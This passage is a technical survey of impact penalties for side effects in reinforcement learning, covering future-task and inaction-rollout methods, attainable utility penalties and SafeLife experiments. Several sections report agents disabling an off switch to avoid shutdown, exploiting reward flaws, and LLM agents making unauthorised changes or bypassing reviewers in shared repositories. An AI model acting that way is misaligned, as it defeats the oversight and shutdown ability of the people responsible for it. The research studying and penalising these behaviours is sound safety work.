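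Two differences limit what this implies for impact penalties. The base policy is a competent way of doing the job, such as a model of human driving, rather than inaction. The penalty also compares two distributions, whereas Krakovna's procedure compares two states at the same step and can weigh a smashed vase more heavily than a moved chair. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports a less encouraging test of distances between occupancy measures. It estimates these distances from 1,000 rollouts in four gridworlds and checks whether any penalty weight would rank a good policy above both a safe starting policy and a policy that exploits a flaw in the reward. In a world with boxes to move, such a weight existed for six of ten random seeds with one type of policy and for none of ten with another. In a world of rocks and diamonds, it never existed.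 A penalty on distance alone can't distinguish a good policy from a bad one that is equally far from the starting policy.

### The future task method

Krakovna and colleagues developed a fuller version of the two-branch comparison in 2020. Their premise is that side effects matter because someone may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment. The agent therefore has a current task and an unknown future task, which begins in the state in which the current task ends. Each possible future task i gives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal state gᵢ, and every state is equally likely to be the goal.

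To remove the interference incentive, Krakovna and colleagues added a second, imaginary agent as a reference. Their Algorithm 2 runs as follows:

1. Place the reference agent in the same initial state as the real agent.
2. At each step T of the current task, draw a future task i at random.
3. Simulate both agents as they pursue gᵢ by the best policy for that task, the real agent from its current state s_T and the reference agent from its own state s′_T. Whichever arrives first waits for the other.
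4. Score γᵏ if both have arrived after k steps, and 0 if either has failed to arrive within a time limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for several sampled tasks, average the scores and multiply by β(1 − γ), or by β if the current task has just ended. Add the result to the task reward.
6. Let the real agent take its next action and the reference agent follow the baseline policy for one step. Return to step 2.

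The factor 1 − γ comes from treating the discount factor as the probability that the current task continues for another step. It also links the method to Krakovna's random N, because the bonus at step T has weight (1 − γ)γ^T in the agent's return, the probability that a geometrically distributed N, counted from 0, equals T. When the current task ends, the final state receives all the remaining probability. The bonuses therefore add up to one comparison of the two branches at a random step, with an average N of 99 for γ = 0.99 if the task goes on indefinitely. The agent receives them along the way instead of all at once at the start.

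Let n be the number of steps that the real agent needs to reach gᵢ and n′ the number that the reference agent needs. The value of the future task is then

Vᵢ(s, s′) = E[γ^max(n, n′)]

because the slower agent decides when both have arrived. In a deterministic environment this equals the smaller of γⁿ and γⁿ′. Take γ = 0.9. If the reference agent needs 3 steps and the real agent 5, the real agent scores 0.59 instead of the 0.73 it would have scored by keeping up, and the shortfall of 0.14 is exactly the relative reachability penalty for that goal. If the real agent needs 3 steps and the reference agent 5, the score is again 0.59, so there is no bonus for having made the goal easier to reach. And if the reference agent can never reach the goal, because by then the customer has eaten the sushi, the real agent scores 0 whether or not it saved the dish.

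From this, Krakovna and colleagues prove that no policy earns more than the baseline policy in a deterministic environment with the task reward set to zero. The larger of n and n′ is at least n′, so the real agent scores at most γⁿ′ on any task. An agent that follows the baseline policy is always in the same state as the reference agent, so it scores exactly γⁿ′.

In the two-state example, where the world moves permanently from x₀ to x₁ unless the agent prevents it, the reference agent is in x₁ from the first step, so a future task of being at x₀ is now worth nothing, whatever the real agent does. A future task of being at x₁ is worth 1 if the real agent has let the world move, but only γ if it is still keeping the world at x₀. The agent therefore earns slightly less by keeping the world at x₀, as long as x₁ has any chance of being the goal.

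### When the environment is random

The proof does not apply to random environments, as an example from Krakovna and colleagues shows. The agent is in a room with a vase, and the baseline policy is to stay put. A human walks in and, 10% of the time, knocks the vase over. The agent should not interfere with the human in those cases, and should not break the vase itself in the other 90%.

The value formula multiplies the two agents' probabilities, which amounts to simulating the two branches independently. For a future task that needs the vase, with no discounting, the vase survives in both branches with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 if the real agent does nothing. If the agent blocks the human, the vase is certain to survive in the agent's own branch, and the probability that it survives in both rises to 0.9. The agent therefore gains 0.09 by interfering, even though the comparison includes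 an inaction baseline.

If the human is clumsy in both branches or in neither, the agent gains nothing by blocking the human. The vase then survives in both branches with probability 0.9 when the agent stays put. Blocking the human cannot raise this probability, because the reference agent still loses its vase 10% of the time. Krakovna and colleagues therefore want the baseline policy to be the best policy for each possible run of chance events, with the random seed held fixed, but they say it is unclear how to implement this outside a simulator.

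One possible route is a model that takes an observed run as input and predicts how it would have gone with different actions and the same chance events. Such a model does not have to predict whether the human would stumble, because the recording already shows whether they did. Kim, Abbasov and colleagues study these models in *Look Back* (November 2026) and find them easier to learn than ordinary ones when the environment's own changes are harder to predict than the effects of an action. They use the predictions in policy-gradient training to separate an action's effect from luck, but do not test them for measuring side effects in impact penalties.

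### Experiments with future tasks

Simulating two agents on every future task requires a complete model, but the agents that Krakovna and colleagues tested didn't have one. As they explored, they used Q-learning to learn the values of a sample of 10 possible future tasks. To move the reference agent, they sampled from the noop outcomes they had experienced, and assumed that nothing changes in states where they hadn't yet tried a noop. Using an exact model of the noop gave similar results.

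Besides the sushi world, the experiments used four gridworlds to test for side effects. In one, a vase stands on the shortest path to the goal. Another is the box world from the 2018 experiments. The other two are variants of the puzzle game Sokoban, in which the agent collects two or three coins among the same number of boxes and can reach the coins sooner by pushing boxes against walls. The experiments compared the future task method with two alternatives, one with no auxiliary reward and one that rewards the agent for being able to return to the starting state. An exact version of the method stored every value in a table, and an approximate version estimated the values with a small neural network that takes a state and a goal as inputs.

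Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β and chose the highest that still let the agent earn the full task reward, or 90% of it for the neural network. This rule no longer relied on a hidden score, so a designer could apply it without knowing what the side effects are.

Agents trained for 50,000 episodes in the simpler worlds. In the coin worlds, the exact agents trained for a million episodes and the neural networks for 100,000. The results are averages over the last 1,000 episodes and across random seeds (10 for the exact agents, 50 for the networks).

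| Side effects per episode | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No auxiliary reward | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reward for reversibility | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, neural network | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The reward for reversibility fails in the box world for the same reason the cruder measure did in 2018. It fails in the coin worlds because the agent cannot put a coin back. The future task method avoids this because it spreads the bonus over many goals, some of which involve moving the boxes again.

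Its results in these four worlds are the same with and without the baseline policy, since nothing in them moves by itself. Only the sushi world tests the baseline, and it is also deterministic, so the experiments do not test the problem with random events.

The exact method removed every side effect it was tested on, but it ran out of memory in a world with three boxes and three coins. The neural network handled that world but left about a third of the side effects in place, compared with an eighth in the vase world. This weakness seems to come from the value estimates, which matter for any penalty based on options, rather than from the comparison with inaction.

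### Environments that can be copied

Nobody has a complete model of a kitchen, but when the environment is software, one can often copy all of it and run the copy. The agent can carry out any action in the copy to see its outcome, so nobody has to write or learn a model.

In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) built this comparison into the game on which Turner and colleagues later tested their penalty. SafeLife extends Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. At the end of an episode of t steps, the benchmark copies the initial board and advances the copy t steps without the agent. Some boards contain cells that create new life at random, so the difference between a single pair of boards would mostly reflect chance. Wainwright and Eckersley therefore run each board for another 1,000 steps and compare how often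 each type of cell occupies each location. The distance between the two patterns is roughly the amount of life that would have to move to turn one pattern into the other, multiplied by how far it would have to move.

The extra steps also capture delayed effects, as inaction rollouts do. Even with these steps, on boards with random cells, two runs without any agent differ by about a tenth of the number of random cells. Wainwright and Eckersley say the baseline takes a lot of computation. They want it used only for testing, because an agent trained on the same measure would learn to satisfy the test rather than avoid side effects in general.

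Copying a working computer, with its files and running programs, used to take too long to do at every step. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du et al., 2026) measured two existing systems that took about a second to save such a state and around half a second to restore it. The paper's own system records only what has changed since the last save. It needs about 11 milliseconds of work to save a state and 2 to restore one, and can start up to 64 copies from a single state. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang et al., 2026) cut the time to copy a running chip-design program from 86.5 seconds to 1.03, without needing administrator rights on the machine. At these speeds, a designer could copy the computer at the start of the episode or at any later step, then run the agent in one copy and leave the other alone.

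Copying a system does not copy the remote services and people it interacts with. *Planarian* (2026) points out that managing an agent's state has to include remote state as well as local. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026), which restores saved web browsers to train agents, closes existing network connections at each restoration and warns that two restored copies may still diverge when outside services are involved. A copied office computer includes the inbox but not the colleagues who would have written to it, so if the agent does nothing, the copy may not change at all. The inaction baseline is then the same as the starting state, and comparing against it cannot reveal whether the agent interfered with anything those colleagues would have done.

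This does no harm in a test where nothing changes unless the agent acts. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gives language models 201 tasks with email, calendars and support tickets, then replays each of the model's changes on a copy of the starting state. Every such change is a departure from inaction. To decide which departures matter, the benchmark compares them with a list of changes the user authorised instead of using a deviation measure. Across 11 models, 15.2% of runs included an unauthorised change, as did 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The list separates intended effects from side effects, but someone has to write one for every task, and impact penalties were supposed to avoid that work.

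*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) measures the harm of a change by undoing it, without running a new rollout. In the paper's shared code repositories, one agent sometimes edits a file as a favour to another, bypassing the reviewer. The favour counts as harmful if it leaves another team's tests failing and undoing only that favour makes them pass again. On tasks designed so that the obvious edit would break something, 43.7% of favours were harmful by this test. The test isolates one change, but it leaves everything else as it was, including whatever the agents did later because of the favour. A rollout without the favour would let those later actions change too.

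*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses full paired rollouts for a different purpose, training a language model to answer questions by searching and reading documents. At a saved decision point, the method restores the state of the search tools twice, carries out the model's chosen action in one copy and an alternative in the other, and lets the same fixed policy finish both. The difference in the final score estimates the decision's value. Because replaying every decision is impractical, the method trains a predictor to estimate the difference and corrects it with a random sample of actual replays. In a small environment where the exact value could be calculated, the replays cut the typical error from 0.116 to 0.067. On one standard test, the trained model got both the answer and the complete supporting evidence right for 56.7% of questions,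 4.2 points more than a model trained with the same access to replays but without the correction.

The search tools in that work run locally and deterministically, so an earlier state can be restored exactly. The same procedure would estimate a stepwise impact penalty if the alternative action were a noop and a deviation measure replaced the final score. If the inaction policy also chose the remaining actions in both branches, the estimate would include inaction rollouts.

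## Inaction rollouts with a model of inaction only

An agent that can predict only what follows the noop cannot simulate its own policy. It can still use inaction rollouts to penalise delayed effects with the stepwise inaction baseline, as long as it calculates the penalty after acting.

### Running both branches forward

Let I(s) be the state that follows a noop in state s, in an environment without randomness. The agent was in s, took action a, and is now in s′. It computes the penalty as follows:

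1. Apply the inaction model once to s. The result, b = I(s), is the baseline state.
2. Apply the model repeatedly to s′, which gives the states s′, I(s′), I(I(s′)) and so on.
3. Apply the model repeatedly to b in the same way.
4. Compare the two sequences with a deviation measure and subtract the result, multiplied by β, from the task reward for a.

This procedure uses only the action's outcome s′, which the agent has already observed. Every other state in the two branches follows from a noop. Naiff and Goel describe the same comparison for a planner, with one action followed by τ − 1 noops in one branch and τ noops in the other, so that both branches end at the same moment. Their formula requires a prediction of the action's outcome, which an agent that has already acted can replace with its observation.

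The baseline branch takes little extra computation. When the agent arrived in s, it ran the model forward from s to judge the action that had brought it there. That rollout, without its first state, is the baseline branch for the next action.

Turner and colleagues give an example of how much impact an agent can miss without rollouts. The agent will be shut down unless it disables its off switch within the first two time steps, and its only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step on which it is running. Disabling the switch at the first step secures a return of 1/(1 − γ). The Q-value of the noop is nearly as high because it is calculated as if the agent acts optimally from the second step onwards. For this reward, that means disabling the switch at the second step. Turner and colleagues therefore calculate a penalty of only 1. A comparison with actual shutdown would give a penalty of 1/(1 − γ),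 or 250 at the discount factor of 0.996 they used in their experiments. Rollouts capture this difference because they keep the agent inactive until the shutdown has happened.

### The rollout value

A designer has to decide at which point the two branches should be compared. Turner and colleagues compare them at a single later step. Krakovna and colleagues average over all later steps, with weights that shrink as the steps get further away. For an option with value function V, they define the rollout value of a state s as

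RV(s) = (1 − γ) · [V(s₀) + γV(s₁) + γ²V(s₂) + …]

where s₀ = s and each later state follows from a noop, so sₖ₊₁ = I(sₖ). The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1, which keeps RV on the same scale as V. The penalty has the same form as before, with rollout values in place of values:

Σₓ wₓ · f(RVₓ(b) − RVₓ(s′))

The agent reaches sₖ by doing nothing for k steps, and V(sₖ) measures how well it could achieve the option from there if it tried its best. One can read the weights as probabilities. Suppose someone switches the agent off and then, at every step including the first, switches it back on with probability 1 − γ. The rollout value is how well the agent can expect to achieve the option once it is back on.

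With undiscounted reachability and no randomness, V cannot rise along an inaction rollout, because it already includes any option that the agent could open by waiting. The rollout adds information about which options close while the agent does nothing.

The agent doesn't have to add up the whole series for each state. Separating the first term from the rest gives

RV(s) = (1 − γ)V(s₀) + (1 − γ) · [γV(s₁) + γ²V(s₂) + …]

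Taking one factor of γ out of the second part leaves (1 − γ) · [V(s₁) + γV(s₂) + …], which is the rollout value of s₁. Since s₁ = I(s),

RV(s) = (1 − γ)V(s) + γRV(I(s))

Krakovna and colleagues print a different recursion, RV(s) = (1 − γ)(V(s) + γRV(I(s))), which applies the factor 1 − γ to both terms. This does not follow from their sum. An option that stays fully open forever has V = 1 in every state, so its rollout value should be 1, but the printed formula gives 0.11 when γ = 0.9. Their recursion for unreachability has the same extra factor, and it also has the reachability R instead of 1 − R. These are presumably misprints, but they matter to anyone who writes code from the formulas, as the example below shows.

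If nothing in the environment moves by itself, then I(s) = s and the recursion reduces to RV(s) = V(s). Rollouts therefore make no difference in the box world, where only the agent can move the box.

### Two steps from the end of the belt

Suppose that γ = 0.9 and the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, where it will break two steps later. V is 1 while the vase is intact, because we assume the agent could lift it off the belt up to the last moment, and 0 once it has broken.

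| Noops after the action | Weight | V if the agent put the vase on the belt | V if it took a noop instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.09 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.081 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 or more | 0.729 in total | 0 | 1 |

Comparing the present states gives a penalty of 0, because the vase is intact in both. The rollout value is 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 with the vase on the belt and 1 with it off the belt, so the rollout penalty is 0.81.

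Working backwards from the end with the recursion gives the same result. Once the vase has broken, the rollout value is 0. One step earlier it is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1, and one step before that, 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. The misprinted formula would give 0.1090 with the vase on the belt and 0.1099 without. The penalty would be less than 0.001, so the agent would have almost no reason to keep the vase off the belt.

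The penalty for a vase that breaks m steps after the action is γᵐ times the penalty for one that breaks at once. At γ = 0.9, a delay of ten steps reduces the penalty to 0.35 times its undelayed value. At γ = 0.996, the same delay reduces it only to 0.96 times that value, and halving it takes 173 steps. Someone who cares as much about a vase that breaks tomorrow as about one that breaks now therefore needs a γ very close to 1.

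This choice doesn't have to affect how V treats distant options, because reachability can have its own discount factor. Krakovna and colleagues set theirs to 0.99 or 1. A designer can therefore give little weight to harm that appears late in the rollout and still count an option as fully open even if the agent would need many steps to reach it.

### Learning the rollout value from noops

The recursion is a special case of a standard equation in reinforcement learning. If an agent follows a fixed policy π, its expected return from state s satisfies

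V^π(s) = r(s) + γ Σₐ π(a | s) Σ p(s″ | s, a) V^π(s″)

where the inner sum runs over the possible next states s″. Krakovna and colleagues used this equation in 2020 to work out how much auxiliary reward a policy earns when there is no task. Now let π be the policy that always takes the noop, and let the reward in each state be (1 − γ)V(s). Only one term of the sum over actions remains, and the equation becomes

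RV(s) = (1 − γ)V(s) + γ Σ p(s″ | s, noop) RV(s″)

So the rollout value is the return of an agent that does nothing forever and receives (1 − γ)V(s) at every step. Finding it means evaluating one known policy, so the agent does not have to search for the best action, and the transition probabilities of its other actions do not appear in the equation.

This form also covers random environments because it averages over the possible outcomes of the noop, although the penalty then compares two averages rather than two particular futures. Krakovna and colleagues gave their recursion only for deterministic environments. They reported no results for the stepwise baseline in the off-switch world because the assumption behind their recursive rollouts failed there.

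An agent can learn RV by trial and error. Whenever it takes a noop in s and arrives in s″, it updates its estimate:

RV(s) ← RV(s) + α · [(1 − γ)V(s) + γRV(s″) − RV(s)]

The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, determines how far each new observation moves the estimate. A single noop provides a valid update, whatever the agent does before and after it, because the equation links each state only to the next. An agent with an inaction model can also simulate any number of noop transitions from any state. Without the model, it has to use real time steps to perform noops, because it can't substitute transitions from its other actions.

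Once the agent has stored these values, it hardly needs to simulate anything. Rearranging the recursion gives the rollout value of the baseline state, or its average if the noop has random outcomes:

RV(b) = [RV(s) − (1 − γ)V(s)] / γ

The agent can therefore compute the penalty from what it has stored for its previous state s and its current state s′. In the belt example, s has V = 1 and RV = 1, so RV(b) = (1 − 0.1)/0.9 = 1, as before.

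### How far to run the model

An agent that compares the branches at a single step has to pick that step in advance. On the belt, the difference is 0 after one noop and 1 after two. Krakovna and colleagues note that such a comparison is simple to compute but misses every effect that appears later. Naiff and Goel list choosing a long enough window as one of the main problems with comparing against future inaction. The right window depends on how long the harm takes to appear, which the designer doesn't know.

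A simulation of the full average has to stop somewhere too. Suppose that the agent keeps only the first K terms and that V lies between 0 and 1. The missing terms add up to at most

(1 − γ)(γᴷ + γᴷ⁺¹ + …) = γᴷ

Each of the two rollout values is then too low by between 0 and γᴷ, so the difference between them is wrong by at most γᴷ. The same bound holds for the whole penalty if the weights wₓ add up to 1 and f is max(·, 0) or the absolute value. To keep the error within a chosen ε, the agent needs at least ln ε / ln γ terms.

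| Discount factor γ | Terms for an error of at most 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 22 | 44 | 66 |
| 0.99 | 230 | 459 | 688 |
| 0.996 | 575 | 1,149 | 1,724 |

The percentages are relative to the largest possible penalty for an option, which is 1. The error can reach the bound. For example, if the agent on the belt keeps only two terms, both rollout values are 0.19 and the penalty is 0 instead of 0.81.

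A better way to stop is to assume that the last state lasts forever and add γᴷV(s_K) to the sum. With K = 2, the agent gets 0.19 + 0.81 × 0 = 0.19 for the vase on the belt and 0.19 + 0.81 × 1 = 1 for the baseline, and both values are exact. This works whenever V has stopped changing by step K. If the agent has learned an estimate of RV, it can add γᴷRV(s_K) instead, which multiplies any error in the estimate by γᴷ. A few dozen simulated steps may then be enough even at γ = 0.996, if the learned values are roughly right.

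Schimpf and Fluri, in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, doubt that an agent could use long rollouts at all. They argue that an agent rarely observes the whole state, and that its uncertainty grows with each simulated step until it can't compute the rollout properly. They consider this worse for the initial inaction baseline, where the simulation starts at the beginning of the episode rather than at the last step. How much this matters depends on γ. At γ = 0.9, everything from step 44 onwards has less than 1% of the weight, so even a useless prediction there does little damage. At γ = 0.996, the same steps still have 84% of the weight. A designer who wants the penalty to cover slow harm needs a high γ, and therefore has to rely on these later predictions.

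### States that the agent has never visited

An agent with only an inaction model has to learn V from experience, but the rollout may lead to states the agent has never experienced.

The experiments of Krakovna and colleagues show what goes wrong in that case. Their agent initially treated every state as unreachable from every other, and it corrected this as it observed transitions. Such an agent therefore estimates that it could reach no other state from one it has never visited. If the unvisited state is in the baseline branch, the agent appears to have had no options to lose, so a measure that counts only losses gives no penalty, even if the action was harmful. If the unvisited state is in the branch that follows the agent's action, the agent appears to have lost nearly all its options, and the penalty may be close to its maximum, even if the action was harmless.

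In a small gridworld this is unlikely to matter for long. An agent that picks at random among four moves and a noop will take ten noops in a row only about once in ten million attempts, but it can usually reach the same states by moving away and coming back while the belt moves. However, it cannot reach states that would occur only after the episode ends. The vase world of Krakovna and colleagues lasts 20 steps, whereas a rollout at γ = 0.996 needs 1,149 terms for 1% accuracy. If the world keeps changing over that time, the agent will have had no chance to learn V for most of the states in the sum.

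One remedy is to make the agent do nothing for part of its training and then let it explore from the resulting state. The agent spends many time steps inactive, learning nothing about its task. A neural network that estimates V from the features of a state can at least give a rough estimate for unvisited states. The quality of that estimate depends on how closely a house left untouched for a week resembles one the agent has just been working in.

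### Which policy to roll out

The rollouts so far assume that the agent does nothing in either branch after the first action. Lindner and colleagues accept this for the baseline branch but object to it for the branch in which the agent acts. If the agent jumps, an inaction rollout predicts what would happen if it left the ground and then did nothing, not even prepare to land. If the rollout predicts that the agent will fall and break something two steps later, the agent receives a penalty of 0.81 at γ = 0.9, the same as for the vase on the belt, even if it actually lands safely every time. The same applies to any skill in which one movement is safe only because another follows. Lindner and colleagues suggest developing other rollout policies, such as the agent's current policy.

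This change requires a complete model, as does any simulation of the agent's own policy, so an agent with only an inaction model cannot make it.

The change also affects what the agent is penalized for. Suppose that nothing moves by itself and that the agent walks towards a vase and breaks it on the fifth step. With inaction rollouts, the first four steps carry no penalty, because the vase would survive if the agent stopped at any of them. The fifth carries a penalty of 1. If the agent's own policy continues the first branch while the baseline branch stays inactive, the rollout already contains the broken vase at the first step. The penalties on successive steps are then 0.66, 0.73, 0.81, 0.9 and 1, or 4.10 in total, and a longer approach would increase the total. This removes one of the main advantages of the stepwise baseline, that it penalizes the agent once for each effect.

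The current policy could continue both branches, as in Meng and colleagues' paired replays for search agents. The baseline agent then also breaks the vase, one step later. The agent is penalized only for the one-step difference each time, which adds up to 0.41 over the whole walk. The off switch raised the same problem, because a noop hardly changes anything if the agent can do the same thing a moment later.

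| Policy after the agent's action | Policy in the baseline branch | Jump with a safe landing | Five-step walk that breaks a vase | Model required to simulate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inaction | inaction | 0.81 | 1 | inaction model |
| current policy | inaction | 0 | 4.10 | complete model |
| current policy | current policy | 0 | 0.41 | complete model |

Naiff and Goel's fixed window avoids the repeated penalties because the agent makes only one comparison per window. But an agent that chooses its policy for the window in advance still needs a complete model.

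Rolling out the current policy also makes the penalty for an action depend on the agent's later choices. For example, if the penalty counts only losses, the agent that has to open the front door to go to the store gets no penalty for opening it when its policy is to close the door behind it, because the rollout shows an intact vase. If its policy is to leave the door open, it is penalized for the broken vase. Q-learning would not turn this difference into the incentive to close the door that inaction rollouts fail to provide, because the penalty for opening the door has already been applied and closing it brings no further benefit. If closing the door takes any effort, the agent learns to leave it open and is penalized each time it opens it.

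A training method that scores whole runs could do better if it used the rest of the agent's real run as the rollout. The run would then include both the decision about the door and what happened to the vase, and a run in which the agent closed the door would receive the higher score. The agent would not need a complete model either. However, it would not know the penalty until the run ended, and harm that appeared after the episode ended would not count.

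Inaction rollouts can be useful even when a complete model is available. Since the noop has the same effect as switching the agent off, they measure what would happen if the agent stopped working immediately after its action. This penalty gives the agent a reason to walk rather than jump, and to put a vase on a table rather than on a moving belt, even if it plans to collect the vase from the belt later. The penalty of 0.81 for the jump is too high if the agent is sure to land safely, but it becomes more reasonable as the chance that someone will cut the power mid-jump increases.

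## Estimating the penalty with no environment model

An agent that cannot predict what follows a noop cannot compute the baseline state b. However, it can learn from experience how much it could still achieve after a given action and after a noop. The difference between these two values can serve as the penalty.

### The attainable utility penalty

Turner and colleagues built their 2019 method on this difference. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on, which may have nothing to do with the task. In the experiments they were random numbers between 0 and 1, one for each state. The agent learns a Q-value function Qᵢ for each of them, and the penalty for taking action a in state s is

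Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, noop)|

This sum grows with the number of auxiliary functions and the size of their rewards, neither of which has anything to do with damage. Turner and colleagues therefore divide it by what the agent could achieve after doing nothing:

Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, noop)

The agent then trains on the reward

R(s, a) − β · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

where R is the task reward and β the weight of the penalty. Suppose that one auxiliary function rewards flowers in the vase and another rewards standing by the door. After a noop the agent could earn 10 from the first and 8 from the second. After smashing the vase it could earn 0 and 8. The penalty is 10 and the scale is 18, so with β = 0.67, the default in the experiments, smashing the vase costs the agent 0.37. Doing nothing always costs 0.

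Random rewards can protect a vase only if an agent that can achieve one goal also tends to be able to achieve others. Turner and colleagues think this is the case. For example, spilt paint interferes with every objective that needs a clean floor, including the one the designer forgot to specify. Turner and colleagues do not assume that the auxiliary set contains the correct reward function.

### Learning the comparison from experience

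Each real step of the agent updates all the auxiliary Q-values at once. When the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in s′, it looks up what each auxiliary function would have paid and applies the Q-learning rule:

Qᵢ(s, a) ← Qᵢ(s, a) + α · [Rᵢ(s, a) + γ maxₐ′ Qᵢ(s′, a′) − Qᵢ(s, a)]

The Q-learning update uses the value of the best next action whether or not the agent takes it, so the agent can learn thirty auxiliary Q-functions while pursuing a different goal. The noop is one of the five actions in the gridworlds, and the agent learns Qᵢ(s, noop) from the times it chose the noop in s. The penalized reward changes as the agent learns the auxiliary Q-values, but Turner and colleagues prove that Q-learning on it still converges under the usual conditions, which include trying every action in every state again and again.

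If the auxiliary rewards depend only on the current state, the reward for s is the same in both terms and cancels:

Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, noop) = γ · (E[Vᵢ(s′)] − E[Vᵢ(b)])

This is the stepwise inaction baseline again. The agent compares the values of b and s′ without finding out what b is.

Once an agent with no environment model has tried an action in a state a few times, it can compute the penalty before taking that action again, whereas an agent with an inaction model has to act first. In a random environment, however, opposite effects can cancel out, because the formula subtracts one average from another and only then takes the absolute value. For example, an action that is as likely to raise Vᵢ by 5 as to lower it by 5 incurs no penalty.

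### The off switch

The formula looks only one step ahead. In Turner and colleagues' shutdown example, the Q-value of the noop assumes that the agent disables the off switch one step later. With γ = 0.996, the penalty therefore comes out far below the 250 that a comparison with actual shutdown would give:

- Q(s, disable) = 1/(1 − γ) = 250
- Q(s, noop) = γ/(1 − γ) = 249
- the penalty for disabling the switch = 250 − 249 = 1

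The true figure is slightly worse than the printed one. Under the paper's definition of the auxiliary reward, the agent also earns 1 on the step when it waits, because it is still running. Waiting is then worth 1 + 0.996 × 250 = 250, so the penalty is 0.

The size of this error determines whether the agent disables the switch. Reaching the goal ends the episode and any chance of further auxiliary reward. Turner and colleagues point out that the penalty there therefore equals the whole scale, so the agent keeps only 1 − β of its task reward of 1, or 0.33 when β = 0.67. A penalty of 1 on a scale of 249 subtracts another 0.003, so the agent still gains by disabling the switch and going to the goal. A penalty of 250 on the same scale would subtract 0.67, leaving about −0.34, so the agent would do better to let the shutdown happen.

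The same thing happens whenever the agent could undo or repeat its action a moment later, as with the vase it puts on a conveyor belt. An action that immediately and permanently destroys an option incurs the full penalty.

Inaction rollouts correct this, and an agent can learn the rollout value from its own noops without a model. In the shutdown case, that value is 250 after disabling the switch and 1 after waiting, so the penalty would be 249. The agent would have to let itself be shut down fairly often during training to learn these values.

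### Five gridworlds

Turner and colleagues tested how much the one-step comparison loses, and at the same time which of their design choices mattered. Each of their five gridworlds tests for one kind of bad behaviour:

- Options: the agent can push a crate irreversibly into a corner on its way to the goal.
- Damage: the agent can bump into a person who is pacing back and forth.
- Correction: the agent can disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode.
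- Offset: the agent earns its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and can then put it back.
- Interference: the agent can stop a pallet that is on its way to a person.

Each episode lasted at most 20 steps, and completing the task earned a reward of 1. If the side effect occurred, the experimenters subtracted 2 from a performance score that the agent never saw. The agent without a model learned 30 random auxiliary functions over 6,000 episodes. It acted at random for the first 4,000 and mostly followed its penalized Q-values for the remaining 2,000.

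All the other agents except an ordinary Q-learner had perfect models and planned nine steps ahead. To judge an action, they simulated it followed by noops up to step 9, and those with an inaction baseline compared the result with the corresponding run of noops. Three of them each changed one design choice, using the starting state as baseline, the initial inaction baseline, or a penalty for losses only. The version of relative reachability tested combined the initial inaction baseline with a penalty for losses only.

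| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility, planner with rollouts | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Attainable utility, no model | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Attainable utility, starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Attainable utility, initial inaction | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Attainable utility, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
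| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

The agent without a model failed only in Correction, for the reason the calculation predicts. It left the switch alone only when β was above 1, but 1 − β is then negative, so no agent finishes by reaching the goal.

Relative reachability failed in the two worlds where its design choices would predict failure. The initial inaction baseline was enough to cause offsetting, and counting only losses was enough to make the agent disable the off switch. Turner and colleagues therefore conclude that their method did better because of the stepwise baseline and the absolute value, and that relative reachability with the same two choices would probably pass all five tests. They did not test that combination. The 2018 experiments by Krakovna and colleagues support the prediction for the vase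 on the belt, but they don't settle it for the off switch because they include no reported results there for the stepwise baseline.

The planners that used attainable utility had perfect models, but they used auxiliary Q-values learned by the agent without a model. The first two rows of the table therefore differ in planning and rollouts, and the rollouts explain the different result in Correction. Those rollouts consist of noops after the first action, so an agent that waited to observe the outcome of its action could have obtained them from an inaction model. The length of the rollout made no difference as long as it was long enough for the relevant event to happen.

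The number of auxiliary functions hardly mattered, and five were enough. The discount factor γ mattered more. With a low γ, the auxiliary values depend mostly on the agent's immediate surroundings, so even walking incurs a large penalty. With γ very close to 1, the agent needs too much experience to learn the values. In Options, a γ of 0.996 worked best.

These results are clear, but they come from small environments where the agent can take no action in every state many times. A table of Q-values is useless when the agent rarely sees the same state twice.

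### SafeLife

In 2020, Turner and colleagues applied the method to SafeLife. The agent sees a window of 25 by 25 cells and earns reward for creating grey cells in marked places or removing red ones. Fragile green patterns are in the way, and the reward does not depend on them.

Neural networks replaced the tables, and one auxiliary function replaced the thirty. Training took five million steps in most of the tasks:

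1. For 100,000 steps the agent moves at random and collects images of the board. A variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them, reduces each image to a single number, which becomes the auxiliary reward.
2. For the next million steps the agent learns Q-values for this reward.
3. For the remaining 3.9 million steps those Q-values stay fixed, and the agent trains on the task reward minus β · |Q(s, a) − Q(s, noop)|. The weight β rises gradually from 0.001 to 0.1, because an agent that faces the full penalty from the beginning may settle on doing nothing.

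The side-effect score follows Wainwright and Eckersley and covers the green cells. Moving a cell one square counts as about 0.2 on their scale, moving it five squares about 0.76, and destroying it 1. As a rule of thumb, disturbing one green pattern adds 4 to the score, and an agent that disturbs nothing scores 0.

| Task | Side effects compared with no penalty | Task reward compared with no penalty |
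|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, few green cells | 28% | higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |
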